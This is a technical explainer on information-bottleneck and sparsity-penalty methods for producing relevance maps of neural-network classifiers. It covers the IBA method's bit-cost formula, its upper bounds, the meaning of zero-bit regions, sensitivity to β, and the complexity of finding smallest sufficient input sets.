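# Information bottlenecks and sparsity penalties for mapping what a classifier uses

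## The idea: a narrow passage between two stages of a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort photographs by the object in them, or film reviews by whether the reviewer liked the film. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute an answer by multiplying and adding millions of numbers through a long series of layers. Nobody can read the reasons for a particular answer from those numbers. Bottleneck methods are one way to find the reasons. The analyst puts a gate in the middle of the network, penalizes everything the gate lets through, and searches for the setting with the lowest penalty at which the network still gives its answer. The signal that gets through at that setting is enough to produce the answer, and a picture of where that signal lies is called a relevance map.

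### Two stages and a map

Cutting a network at one of its layers divides it into two stages. The first stage takes the input x and computes a list of numbers, the activations r. The second stage takes r and computes a probability for each class. If no connection skips the cut, all the information the second stage gets about x is in r. In image networks, r usually keeps the layout of the picture. Each activation, or unit, corresponds to a rough position, so a score for the unit is also a score for that patch of the image. The cut can also be made at the input, where the units are pixels or words.

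A relevance map shows what the second stage depends on for one particular input. Any such map rests on choices that the network does not settle. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that divide the credit for a prediction among the input's features and conclude that none is free of assumptions. Each requires, for instance, a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A bottleneck map also rests on assumptions (the penalty, the test of survival, the replacement for blocked signal, and the place of the cut), but the analyst has to write them all down before the search can start.

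### Bits, nats and divergence

A cost on signal needs a unit of measurement, and one candidate comes from information theory. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of cats and dogs, half of each, and one of its units comes on for 90% of the cats and 10% of the dogs. Someone who has not looked at the unit can only put the odds at 50:50. Someone who sees it on can put them at 90:10. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the informed distribution p lies from the uninformed distribution q:

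D(p‖q) = Σ p · log₂(p/q) = 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. When the unit is off, the probabilities of cat and dog are swapped, so the divergence is again 0.53 bits. The average over both states is therefore also 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between the unit and the class. It would be 1 bit if the unit's state always identified the class, and zero if the two were unrelated. In general, the mutual information I(X;Z) is the average of D(p(z|x)‖p(z)) over all values of x. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 gives the result in nats (0.37 in the example; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

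### Keeping what predicts the label

The bottleneck principle is older than its use on neural networks. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from a problem in data compression. A recording of speech takes far more bits than a transcript of it, so a great deal of the sound can go without any loss of words. But the standard theory of lossy compression works only once somebody has specified which errors matter, and for speech nobody could. Their way round this was to name a second variable, Y. If Y is the transcript, the relevant part of the sound is whatever predicts the words; if Y is the speaker's identity, the relevant part is different, though the recording is the same. With X for the original signal and Z for its compressed version, the aim is to

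maximise I(Z;Y) − β · I(Z;X)

A larger β means more compression, until in the limit every input gets the same code, while a β near zero allows arbitrarily fine detail. (The 1999 paper attaches its β to I(Z;Y) instead, so there a larger β means less compression. Later papers use either convention.) Tishby and colleagues also proved that, for the best code, the penalty for giving an input x the code z is D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)). It therefore follows from the objective, without being assumed, that inputs can share a code to the extent that they support the same predictions about Y.

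For images the objective was useless as it stood. Computing I(Z;X) requires p(z), the distribution of codes over every possible input, and outside of small discrete problems and Gaussian data nobody could evaluate it. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both terms with bounds that a network can optimise. For I(Z;Y) they trained a decoder q(y|z) to guess the label from the code. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the decoder's average log-probability for the right label, plus a constant, can never exceed I(Z;Y), so lowering the ordinary classification loss raises a floor under that term. For I(Z;X) they swapped the unknown p(z) for a fixed reference distribution q(z), such as a standard Gaussian, and the same fact about KL divergence turns the result into a ceiling. The two bounds together give a loss to minimise, averaged over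 the training data:

−log q(y|z) + β · D(p(z|x)‖q(z))

The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for z, then adds random noise of that spread to the mean, which lets gradients pass through the sampling step. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this cut the error rate from 1.38% for a plain network to 1.13%. The error rose sharply once β exceeded about 0.01, where the information in the code fell below log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, too little to tell ten digits apart. But the best networks passed roughly 10 to 100 bits, as measured by the upper bound. Some of that excess may come from the bound being loose, but it is still a reason not to assume that a task needs all the bits that pass.

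Chalk, Marre and Tkacik (2016), in *Relevant sparse codes with variational information bottleneck*, independently found the same kind of bound, and one of their experiments shows what it means for a code to serve Y. They used a linear code to recover clean image patches, made of small bars, from copies with noise running vertically. The code used few of its bits for vertical features, which the noise made unreliable. It could not reproduce vertical bars even when they had no noise.

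In classification, varying β may not trace out the trade-off. *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, a later paper on the same optimisation problem, points out that when the label is a deterministic function of the input, a single code can be optimal for every β. The paper squares the compression term to fix this. The result concerns codes of any form, while the methods that follow allow only a gate on existing activations.

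### From compression to a mask

The code in the MNIST experiment was a vector of 256 numbers with no position in the image, and nobody could draw it as a map. To get a map, z has to keep the shape of r, with a separate gate on every unit. The template is

z = m·r + (1−m)·n

minimise (fidelity term) + β · (cost of the mask)

Here m is the mask, with one value between 0 and 1 for each unit, and n is the fill. At m = 1 the unit passes unchanged, at m = 0 the second stage receives only the fill, and values in between mix the two. The fill is needed because the second stage must receive some value for every unit. It can be zero, an average or random noise. The fidelity term grows as the prediction gets worse. By contrast, training a sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for breaking activations into simpler features, penalises errors in reconstructing the activations themselves, whether or not those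 errors would change a decision.

Different lines of work have arrived at this formula. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, applied it to pixels, with an average colour or noise as the fill (they also tried blurring). Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, came to it from compression theory. They first treated each pixel as either kept or randomised, and looked for the smallest set of kept pixels that holds the classifier's score nearly constant. They proved that even approximating the size of this set to within any useful factor is NP-hard, so they used masks with intermediate values instead, which gradient descent can adjust. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, moved the gate to an inner layer of a trained network and used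 noise as the fill.

These methods penalize different quantities. Macdonald and colleagues penalize the sum of the mask values, which stands in for the number of open units. Schulz and colleagues penalize an estimate of the bits that pass. At the same mask setting, a unit far from its average activation adds more bits than one at its average, but both add the same amount to a count. In some cases, the two kinds of penalty behave similarly. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020), Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues gave each sentence of a text a probability of staying open and penalized the KL divergence from a fixed expected rate. With that rate at 10%, a sentence certain to stay open adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to the penalty and one certain to close adds about 0.15, so the information penalty works much like a penalty on each open sentence.

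There are three ways to obtain the mask. The analyst can fit it afresh for each input by gradient descent, or train a mask predictor, a second network that outputs the mask in one pass. Schulz and colleagues tried both on classifiers whose weights they kept fixed. The mask and the classifier can also be trained together, as in the work of Paranjape and colleagues and, more recently, of Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*. Joint training changes what the map describes, because the classifier has adapted to the gate. Fitting masks to a finished network avoids this but can take a lot of computation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal units of language models, used two mask-learning methods as baselines, one with an L1 penalty on the sum of the mask values and one with an L0 penalty on the count of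 open units. Training their masks at a range of sparsity levels took about 50 times as much computation as the paper's own method.

### Sufficient, necessary, used

If the search ends with a few units open, it does not follow that the classifier used those units and ignored the rest, as a toy example shows. A road-sign classifier has two units at the cut. One is 1 when the sign is red, and the other is 1 when it has eight sides. The second stage adds them and answers "stop sign" if the sum is at least 1. The photograph shows an ordinary stop sign, so both units are 1. Let the fill be 0, let the fidelity term be 0 if the answer stays the same and 1 if it changes, and let the sparsity penalty be the number of open units, weighted by β = 0.1.

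| Open units | Sum | Answer | Fidelity term + β · cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 2 | stop sign | 0.2 |
| Colour only | 1 | stop sign | 0.1 |
| Shape only | 1 | stop sign | 0.1 |
| None | 0 | other | 1.0 |

The masks with the lowest penalty keep one cue and drop the other, and the objective has the same value whichever cue they keep. With fractional masks and a penalty on their sum, keeping half of each cue would do equally well. The same classifier and photograph can therefore produce a map of colour, a map of shape or a faint map of both.

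Each cue is sufficient, because the answer stays the same when that cue is kept and everything else is replaced. Neither cue is necessary, because replacing it alone doesn't change the answer. The second stage uses both, since both contribute to the sum of 2 on the intact photograph. A map that shows only the colour correctly identifies a sufficient cue, but it doesn't show which cues are necessary or which ones the second stage uses.

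The map depends on the objective. Fong and Vedaldi distinguish a preservation game, which searches for the smallest region that keeps the score, from a deletion game, which searches for the smallest region whose removal destroys it. On the stop sign, preservation returns one cue and deletion returns both. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both notions precisely for sets of features. A set is ε-sufficient if fixing its features and drawing all others at random from a reference distribution keeps the average prediction within ε of the original. It is ε-necessary if randomising only the features in the set brings the average prediction within ε of its value when every feature is random. The pair of cues is therefore necessary, but neither cue is necessary on its own. The paper proposes minimising a weighted sum of the shortfalls from sufficiency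 and necessity, which would select the pair on the stop sign if the set could contain two units.

The problem arises from the "or" in the classifier. If the second stage required both red and eight sides, dropping either unit would lose the answer, so the bottleneck would keep both. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, draw the same contrast for activation patching, which overwrites a network's activations with ones saved from another input. In an "or" circuit, restoring either component in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back, while corrupting only one in a clean run has no effect. In an "and" circuit, restoring only one component has no effect, while corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives a similar separation between two effects in an idealised model,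 where the strength of one does not limit the strength of the other without further assumptions.

Schulz and colleagues therefore guarantee only that regions scoring zero bits are not necessary for the prediction, and they note that information from these regions "might still be used when no noise is added". They add that a photograph with several objects of the same class contains redundant evidence, and the fitted mask may discard some of it. A high score also does not mean that a region is necessary, as the surviving cue on the stop sign shows. Formby and colleagues call their maps causal explanations of the features sufficient for a prediction. "Sufficient" is fair because the mask intervenes on the input, but the classifier can still use everything outside the map when it runs on the unmasked image.

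Such redundancy occurs in real networks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" in language models, which normally contribute little to a task but take over when an experimenter disables the component that usually performs it. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so removal revealed only the remaining 30%. A mask that closed the original component but left the backup open could preserve the answer, and the resulting map would credit a component that had contributed little before masking.

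## Noise as the bottleneck: relevance measured in bits

Schulz and colleagues call their method Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA). The noise it uses as a fill limits how precisely anyone could recover the original signal, and that precision can be measured in bits using information theory. They tested two ways to obtain the mask and recommend fitting it separately for each image, which did better than predicting it with a second network.

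### Fitting a mask to one image

Before any fitting, the analyst runs many images through the first stage and records the mean μ and the variance σ² of each unit. The software package that Schulz and colleagues released, IBA, takes 10,000 images for this by default. The gate then mixes the unit's activation r with Gaussian noise ε of the same mean and variance:

z = m·r + (1−m)·ε

At m = 0 the second stage receives a value that is ordinary for that unit but unrelated to the image. The noise is chosen to match the unit's usual values because the second stage learned from values in that range. With a different replacement, the prediction might fail because the input was unfamiliar, even if no necessary information was missing. The match is imperfect at intermediate settings. If m is 0.5 for every image, for example, z has only half the variance of r.

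The search works on one number α per unit, with m = 1/(1+e^−α), so m stays between 0 and 1 whatever value α takes. Every α starts at 5. That puts m at about 0.993, and the classifier begins with nearly all of its signal. Ten steps of Adam, a common variety of gradient descent, then lower the loss

−ln p(y|z) + β · (cost summed over all units)

where y is the class the analyst wants explained. The first part, the fidelity term, is the classifier's usual cross-entropy loss, which again stands in for I(Z;Y). Each step uses 10 copies of the image with different noise, so one map takes 100 runs of the classifier. The recipe has changed little since. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, also take 10 steps, with 5 copies.

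With a learning rate of 1, Adam moves an α by about 1 per step as long as successive gradients point the same way. Ten steps can therefore take a gate from α = 5 to about −5, or m ≈ 0.007, but not much further, so no gate closes completely. The fit ends after ten steps even if the loss is still falling.

Without smoothing, the mask can break up into a grid, because many layers skip positions. For example, a filter that covers one position and moves two at a time reads only one position in four, so the fit can shut the other three at no loss. The grid is accurate in the sense that those units don't reach the filter's output, but it reflects the filter's stride rather than the photograph. Schulz and colleagues show the pattern in an early layer of ResNet-50, one of the two image classifiers they studied, and remove it by blurring the mask with a Gaussian kernel throughout the fit. Blurring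 only the finished map would not be equivalent, because blurring during the fit also averages the gradients of neighbouring positions.

The blur removes fine detail and spreads important regions into their surroundings. With the package's default kernel, which has a standard deviation of one position, a position whose neighbours are all shut can open only to about m = 0.16.

Each position in such a layer has one unit per channel, and different channels respond to different visual patterns. At the layers where Schulz and colleagues fitted their masks, ResNet-50 and their other classifier, VGG-16, each have 28 × 28 positions with 512 channels, or 401,408 units. To draw the map, IBA adds up the estimated information over the 512 channels at each position, converts it to bits and enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation. One VGG-16 map in the paper shows up to 3 bits per pixel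 on monkeys' faces and close to zero on a tree.

These last steps introduce their own errors. The project page for *InputIBA*, a later variant that computes the information at the pixels, shows an IBA map with information on a trashcan and on the borders of the photograph. The page attributes this to combining the channels, and the blur to enlarging the map. Calling the trashcan irrelevant is a human judgement, though, and a classifier may well respond to trashcans.

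### The cost of one unit

Once r and m are fixed, the only randomness left in z is the noise. So z is Gaussian, with mean m·r + (1−m)·μ and standard deviation (1−m)·σ. With the gate shut, z would be Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The cost of the unit is the KL divergence of the first distribution from the second. For two Gaussians with means a and b and standard deviations s and σ, the divergence in nats is

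ln(σ/s) + [s² + (a−b)²] / (2σ²) − ½

Here s = (1−m)σ, and a − b = m(r−μ). Writing t = (r−μ)/σ for the number of standard deviations between the activation and its mean gives

cost = −ln(1−m) + ½[(1−m)² + m²t²] − ½

For a unit two standard deviations above its mean and a half-open gate, that is 0.69 + 0.63 − 0.50 = 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. Other settings come out as follows, in bits:

| m | Activation at its mean (t = 0) | Two standard deviations away (t = 2) |
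|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.993 | 6.5 | 9.3 |

A unit whose activation is exactly its mean μ still adds to the measured information when its gate is open. The open gate keeps z close to μ, whereas z would scatter around μ with the full spread σ if the gate were shut. This narrower spread also counts as information about the image.

As m approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit. The remaining noise has standard deviation (1−m)σ, and each time it halves, z determines r to twice the precision, which adds one bit. An activation is a real number, so its exact value would take infinitely many binary digits. The penalty is therefore infinite at m = 1 for every unit, whatever its activation, and the fit has to start with m slightly below 1 instead of from the unmodified classifier. The gradient stays moderate because the search adjusts α rather than m. The term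 −ln(1−m) equals ln(1+e^α), which is almost α when α is large, so each increase of 1 in α then adds about one nat.

When the mask value m is close to 0, the information penalty is approximately m²(1 + t²/2), so opening a unit slightly adds almost nothing. Suppose two units carry the same evidence, each with t = 2. Opening one of them to 0.2 adds 0.12 nats, while opening both to 0.1 adds 0.06 nats in total. A penalty on the sum of the mask values would be the same in both cases. The information penalty therefore favours spreading redundant evidence thinly over several units, and IBA maps tend to fade out gradually, whereas a penalty on the number of open units would favour a sharp edge.

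The formula also explains why the package, as a safeguard, never uses a σ below 0.01. A unit that is almost always zero might have a σ of 0.001. An activation of 0.1 would then lie 100 standard deviations from the mean, and at m = 0.5 the formula would give 1,250 nats. With σ raised to 0.01, it gives about 13 nats.

### Why the cost is an upper bound

The quantity the method is meant to limit is the mutual information I(R;Z) between the activations and what gets through. Schulz and colleagues bound it as Alemi and colleagues did, with a reference distribution q(z) in place of the unknown p(z). Here q(z) is the Gaussian that z follows when every gate is shut. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm splits the mutual information into two parts:

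I(R;Z) = average of D(p(z|r)‖q(z)) − D(p(z)‖q(z))

The first part is the average from the formula above. The second is never negative, so leaving it out can make the result too large but never too small. This holds for any distribution of the real activations. The choice of q affects only the size of the overestimate.

For a single unit, the overestimate can be tiny. If the unit's activations are Gaussian and m is 0.9 for every image, the true information is 3.18 bits and the upper bound averages 3.19. But q treats all units as independent. Add a second unit that always has the same activation as the first, with its own noise, and the bound doubles to 6.38 bits, while the true information rises only to 3.67 because the second noisy reading mostly repeats the first. Neighbouring units in an image network overlap heavily. Elflein's review of the method, *Why did my Neural Network do that?*,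 therefore objects that regions the decision does not depend on could get high scores. According to *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), the bound gets worse close to the pixels because the Gaussian assumption fits less well there. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020), which scores the words of a text, defends the overestimate on the grounds that the true information cannot be negative, so pushing an upper bound towards zero also pushes the true value down.

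That defence works for low scores, but a rough calculation suggests that high scores need more caution. At the setting Schulz and colleagues preferred, the average information penalty they report for ResNet-50 is 0.098 per unit, or about 39,000 nats over the whole layer. Naming one of the 1,000 classes takes only about 10 bits. Part of the excess comes from overlapping units, and the rest arises because the penalty measures information about the activations, whether or not it is relevant to the class. Three bits per pixel on a monkey's face therefore means that the fit kept the activations there fairly precise, not that each pixel supplies three bits of evidence for "monkey".

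### What zero bits guarantees

Schulz and colleagues use a photograph of a locomotive to show why a guarantee is useful. A map might highlight the tracks and give the train a low score. With most methods, nobody could tell whether the classifier did not rely on the train or the map was wrong.

In IBA a unit scores zero bits only if m = 0, and then the second stage receives only noise from it. If the classifier still predicts "locomotive" when all the units over the train score zero, the signal from those units was not necessary for the prediction. This holds whether or not the activations are Gaussian or independent, so the objections to the high scores do not apply. *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2021) relies on the same guarantee in medicine. The guarantee covers all the zero-scoring regions together, because all the gates act at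 once. Removing one region at a time cannot show this, since each region might be dispensable only while the others remain.

The untouched network may still use the train. The train and the tracks may each be enough alone, like the colour and shape of the stop sign. A region may also score zero because it counts against the answer. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the cat lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.6. When the map is fitted for "dog", shutting the gates over the cat improves the prediction and saves bits, so the cat scores zero even though it had a large effect on the original output. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, criticise the method because a KL divergence is never negative, so the map cannot mark evidence against a class.

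The guarantee also applies to units in a layer, not to the image pixels under them. In VGG-16, each position at the usual layer covers 8 × 8 pixels on the map, but its activations depend on a patch 60 pixels wide. Pixels under a shut position may therefore still affect the prediction through an open neighbour.

Finally, real scores only get close to zero. A gate that closes further at each of the ten steps ends near m = 0.007, where an average unit scores about 0.00007 nats. Over the layer's 401,408 units that adds up to 27 nats, or 39 bits, which in principle is more than enough to identify the class. But the classifier seems unable to use such faint signals. When Schulz and colleagues set the penalty so high that nearly everything was noise, the probability of the correct class fell to zero.

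### When the mask depends on the image

So far m has been fixed. In IBA, the fit chooses m for each image, so the mask itself carries information about the image. Suppose a unit's activation r is exactly at its mean μ for both a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, so r doesn't help to tell them apart. If the fit sets m to 0.9 for the cat and 0.1 for the dog, z stays close to μ for the cat but scatters widely for the dog, so the amount of noise alone distinguishes the two.

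The bound still holds because the formula for the number of bits includes this effect. It gives the unit 2.61 bits on the cat and 0.01 on the dog, an average of 1.31, while telling two equally likely photographs apart takes 1 bit. In general, the average remains an upper limit as long as q is the same for every image and the formula uses each image's own mask.

The bound becomes looser because, as Schulz and colleagues show, the mean of z shifts away from μ by the covariance between mask and activation. For example, suppose a unit is one standard deviation above its mean on half the images and one below on the other half, and the fit sets m to 0.9 for the high values and 0.1 for the low ones. The mean of z is then 0.4 standard deviations too high, so q describes the passed signal less well. The bound also applies only to the average over images. A single image with an unusual activation pattern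 can contribute more to the mutual information than the bits computed for it, so the bits on one map are not strictly an upper limit for that image.

Huang and colleagues face a related difficulty in their variant, where a network predicts the overall strength of the noise from the input. They warn that "the noise scale itself may carry sample-specific information". Some results proved for noise of a fixed strength then hold only approximately.

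More seriously, the mask depends on the label as well as the image, because the fidelity term in the loss contains the class y. ResNet-50 ranks the correct class first for 76.0% of the test images. With masks fitted at a moderate β, it does so for 100% of them, even though the gate has replaced much of the signal with noise. Schulz and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of negative evidence, which is plausible, but that evidence could be identified as negative only by using the correct label. When their second network predicted masks from the image alone, accuracy never rose above 76.1%.

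The average cost still covers whatever the mask reveals about the label, but the meaning of the map changes. If the classifier got an image wrong, a map fitted to the correct class shows evidence that could have supported that class, while the classifier may have based its actual answer on something else. Even if the classifier was right, the fit usually pushes the probability close to 1, so the map explains a more confident prediction than the one the analyst set out to explain. Using the predicted class as y avoids the first problem but not the second.

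### The effect of β

Because the loss adds up the cost of hundreds of thousands of units, Schulz and colleagues express β as a multiple of 1/k, where k is the number of units. A β of 10/k thus multiplies the average cost per unit by 10. (The package's default setting of β = 10 means the same thing, since the package averages the cost before weighting it.) Their results for ResNet-50 show what happens as the weight rises:

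| β | Cost after fitting, as a share of the starting cost | Correct class ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01/k | 127% | 100% |
| 0.1/k | 21% | 96.3% |
| 1/k | 10% | 100% |
| 10/k | 3.9% | 98.4% |
| 100/k | 0.8% | 42.7% |

Relative shares are safer to use here than absolute values, because the paper gives a starting value of 2.5 per unit, while the formula yields 5.0 nats for an average unit at m ≈ 0.993.

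A penalty of 0.01/k is too weak to close the gates, and some end up further open than they started. Between 0.1/k and 10/k, the number of bits falls to less than a fifth, while the predicted class is still correct for nearly every image. The maps for 0.1/k and 1/k look alike, except that the map for 0.1/k contains more bits. At 100/k, the fit also removes evidence that the prediction needed. From 1000/k upwards, the map is uniform and the probability of the correct class is zero.

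The collapse is easy to predict. If the classifier spread its guess evenly over the 1,000 classes when every gate was shut, its cross-entropy would be ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats. A mask with a larger penalty than that would have a higher total loss than shutting every gate, so at β = 1000/k the unweighted penalty has to average less than 0.007 nats per unit. An average unit reaches that limit at m ≈ 0.07, where the second stage receives almost pure noise.

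Schulz and colleagues chose β = 10/k by a grid search that maximised the score on one of their own benchmarks. They also argue that a unit such as the bit gives scores an "absolute frame of reference" for comparing models and images. In the table, however, raising β from 1/k to 10/k removes about 60% of the bits and hardly changes the accuracy, so the number of bits on a region depends as much on β as on the region. Comparisons need the same β, layer and number of steps, and even then the amount of overlap between units may differ between models.

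Later versions of the method are also sensitive to β. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) adapted IBA to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. The adapted method, M2IB, has no class label, so its fidelity term measures how well the masked image or caption still matches its counterpart. Zhu and colleagues ran it with 18 values of β from 0.01 to 0.9, on a scale that is not comparable with the multiples of 1/k. One measure was the drop in match score after removing the parts that the map rates as unimportant, so lower is better. On a collection of captioned web images, the drop for image maps rose from 0.87 at the smallest β to 2.97 at the largest. For text maps, the drop was lowest at β = 0.02, where it was 0.93, and was 1.71 at the usual setting of 0.1. No value of β was best for every dataset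 and measure.

Huang and colleagues report that their variant is less sensitive to β because it requires less fidelity when the caption fits the image poorly. An ordinary bottleneck requires the same fidelity for every image-caption pair, so it produces a map even for a caption unrelated to the image.

### Variation between runs

The noise is random, so two fits to the same image can differ. Schulz and colleagues say that the maps "may vary slightly" for this reason, but Zhu and colleagues blame the sampled noise for numerous local optima, in which different runs get stuck. The shape of the information penalty may reduce this variation, since the penalty is smaller when two redundant cues share the bits than when one is chosen. Separate runs are then less likely to settle on different cues.

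Good measurements of the variation are hard to find. Huang and colleagues repeated a test with five random seeds, measuring how well each map overlapped with the object described in a caption. For M2IB, the overlap on correctly captioned images was 14.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. But Grad-CAM, which computes its map from gradients without sampling, had a standard deviation of 3.3 points in the same test. The seeds must therefore have changed something besides the noise in the fit, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the variation that noise causes.

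Zhu and colleagues remove both the randomness and β by giving up the fitted mask. Their method multiplies all activations by a single number λ, raises λ from 0 to 1 in small steps, and records how much each unit's change raises or lowers the match score at each step. These contributions sum to the difference in score between λ = 1 and λ = 0. Some can be negative, as when a region showing a cat lowers the score for "dog". The contributions are not measured in bits, because the argument behind the method lets the noise shrink to zero, and the information bound then grows without limit for any λ above zero, as it does in IBA when m approaches 1. The method also scales every unit equally, so it never shuts off one region while leaving the rest open. A score of zero therefore does not guarantee, as it does in IBA, that the classifier can do without the region.

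## Sparsity penalties: charging for open units

An analyst can count the open units instead of estimating the bits that pass a gate. Counting needs no formula for information, and penalising the count can shut gates completely. The count also fits a question that is easy to state: how little of the input would have been enough for this prediction? Nobody knows an efficient way to find that smallest part, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to think none exists. Practical methods therefore penalise a substitute for the count, and different substitutes give different maps of the same prediction.

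### The smallest set that keeps the score

Macdonald and colleagues took their definition from lossy compression, where the rate is the amount of data sent and the distortion is the damage done to the message. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, illustrate it with two people. Alice has a photograph that a network classifies as a monkey, and she may send Bob only a limited number of its pixels. Bob fills in the rest at random and runs the same network. Alice does best to send the pixels that hold the score for "monkey" near its original value. The rate is the number of pixels she sends, and the distortion of a set S of pixels is

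D(S) = average over random fills of ½ · (Φ(x) − Φ(y))²

where Φ is the classifier's score, x is the photograph, and y agrees with x on S and is random elsewhere. The explanation is the smallest S that keeps D(S) within a limit set by the analyst.

If the inputs are zeros and ones and the classifier answers yes or no, the distortion is half the probability that the answer changes. A limit on distortion then amounts to requiring that the answer survive with some probability δ. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, use a small classifier that is convenient for trying this out. It has three inputs and answers yes if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 0. On the input 1, 1, 1 it answers yes. Fixing some of the inputs and setting each of the others to 0 or 1 by a fair coin gives these probabilities:

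| Inputs fixed at 1 | Probability that the answer is still yes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.625 |
| x₁ | 0.75 |
| x₃ | 0.25 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |

For δ = 0.7, x₁ alone is a smallest sufficient set, and so is x₂ alone. But adding x₃ to x₁ lowers the probability to 0.5, so a larger set can fail where a smaller one succeeds. This happens because x₃ = 1 counts against "yes", and random filling removes this evidence half of the time. A smallest set therefore tends to leave out inputs that count against the prediction, as IBA does with the cat in a map fitted for "dog". When searching for a sufficient set, we also can't assume that adding inputs will raise the probability.

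### Why exact answers are out of reach

A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, so there are about 10²³⁶ possible sets of pixels. Checking them all would mean working out, for each set, how the classifier responds to every way of filling in the other pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that there is no general shortcut, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. They show that deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k inputs exists is NP^PP-complete for any δ from ½ up to but not including 1, which means that the problem belongs to the class NP^PP and is as hard as any problem in it.

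NP covers searches in which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one is slow. PP covers questions about whether more than half of a huge number of cases have some property. NP^PP combines both difficulties, so there are too many candidate sets to try, and checking even one of them is a hard counting problem.

Sampling removes most of the second difficulty. An analyst can draw a few thousand random fills and count how often the classifier's answer stays the same. This estimate can mislead only if the true probability is very close to δ. Wäldchen and colleagues allow for this by requiring the method only to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that fall short of it by some margin. Checking a set is then easy, but searching for one is as hard as before.

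It might seem enough to find a set that is reasonably small. The second theorem rules this out as well. With d inputs, marking all of them as relevant gives a set at most d times too large. Unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any fixed α between 0 and 1. With 784 pixels and α = 0.1, that factor is about 400. (The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with d, so strictly it excludes nothing at one particular size.)

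The proof shows that a good approximation could be used to solve satisfiability, the standard hard problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Macdonald and colleagues build a classifier that outputs yes if the formula is true or if every variable in a long extra list is 1, then explain its output on the input where everything is 1. If some assignment satisfies the formula, a small set is enough. It fixes the variables that should be 1, and the classifier uses several copies of each variable so that the others come out as 0 almost every time. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the output can be yes only when the whole list is 1, so the set must contain nearly all of the list. The list is so long that even a crude estimate of the set's size would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

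*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves a similar limit on approximation for networks with the common ReLU activation when the fill is a fixed baseline rather than random. Checking a set then takes a single run of the network, so the hardness must come from the search.

These worst-case results, about classifiers constructed to be difficult, show that no efficient method can always find the smallest sufficient set. A small map from such a method is therefore an upper limit on how much of the input was needed, because a smaller sufficient set may exist. The results don't show that the smallest set is hard to find for a particular trained network and photograph.

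*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the goal from finding the smallest sufficient set to finding a subset-minimal one, which contains no smaller sufficient set, though a different sufficient set may be smaller. This is easier for decision trees but still requires repeated calls to a solver for NP problems. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) relaxes the goal further, to locally minimal sets, and finds them in polynomial time for decision trees and several other restricted families of classifiers, but neither paper's methods extend to deep image networks.

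Another option is to explain a classifier's answers over a whole dataset, although this cannot show why the network called a particular photograph a monkey. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) compares explanations of one prediction with "global" explanations, in which a single set of features has to preserve the answers on average over the dataset. Fixing another feature can never lower that average, though it can lower the probability for one input, as in the table above. Dropping features one at a time until no more can be dropped therefore leaves a set with no superfluous features. The paper proves that such a set can be found in polynomial time for any classifier, including neural networks, when a fixed dataset supplies the fills. It also proves that the size of the smallest global set can be approximated to within a constant factor, while no bounded approximation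 is possible for a single prediction.

### Fractional masks and the L1 penalty

For single predictions, then, the usual course is to use fractional masks and penalise the sum of their values, known as the L1 norm of the mask. The method minimises

D(m) + β · (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_d)

Gradient descent may stop at a local minimum of this objective. Each step requires the expected distortion, which is half the squared shift in the average score plus half the variance of the score under the random fill. A mask can therefore have high distortion even if the average score does not shift, because the score varies from one fill to the next.

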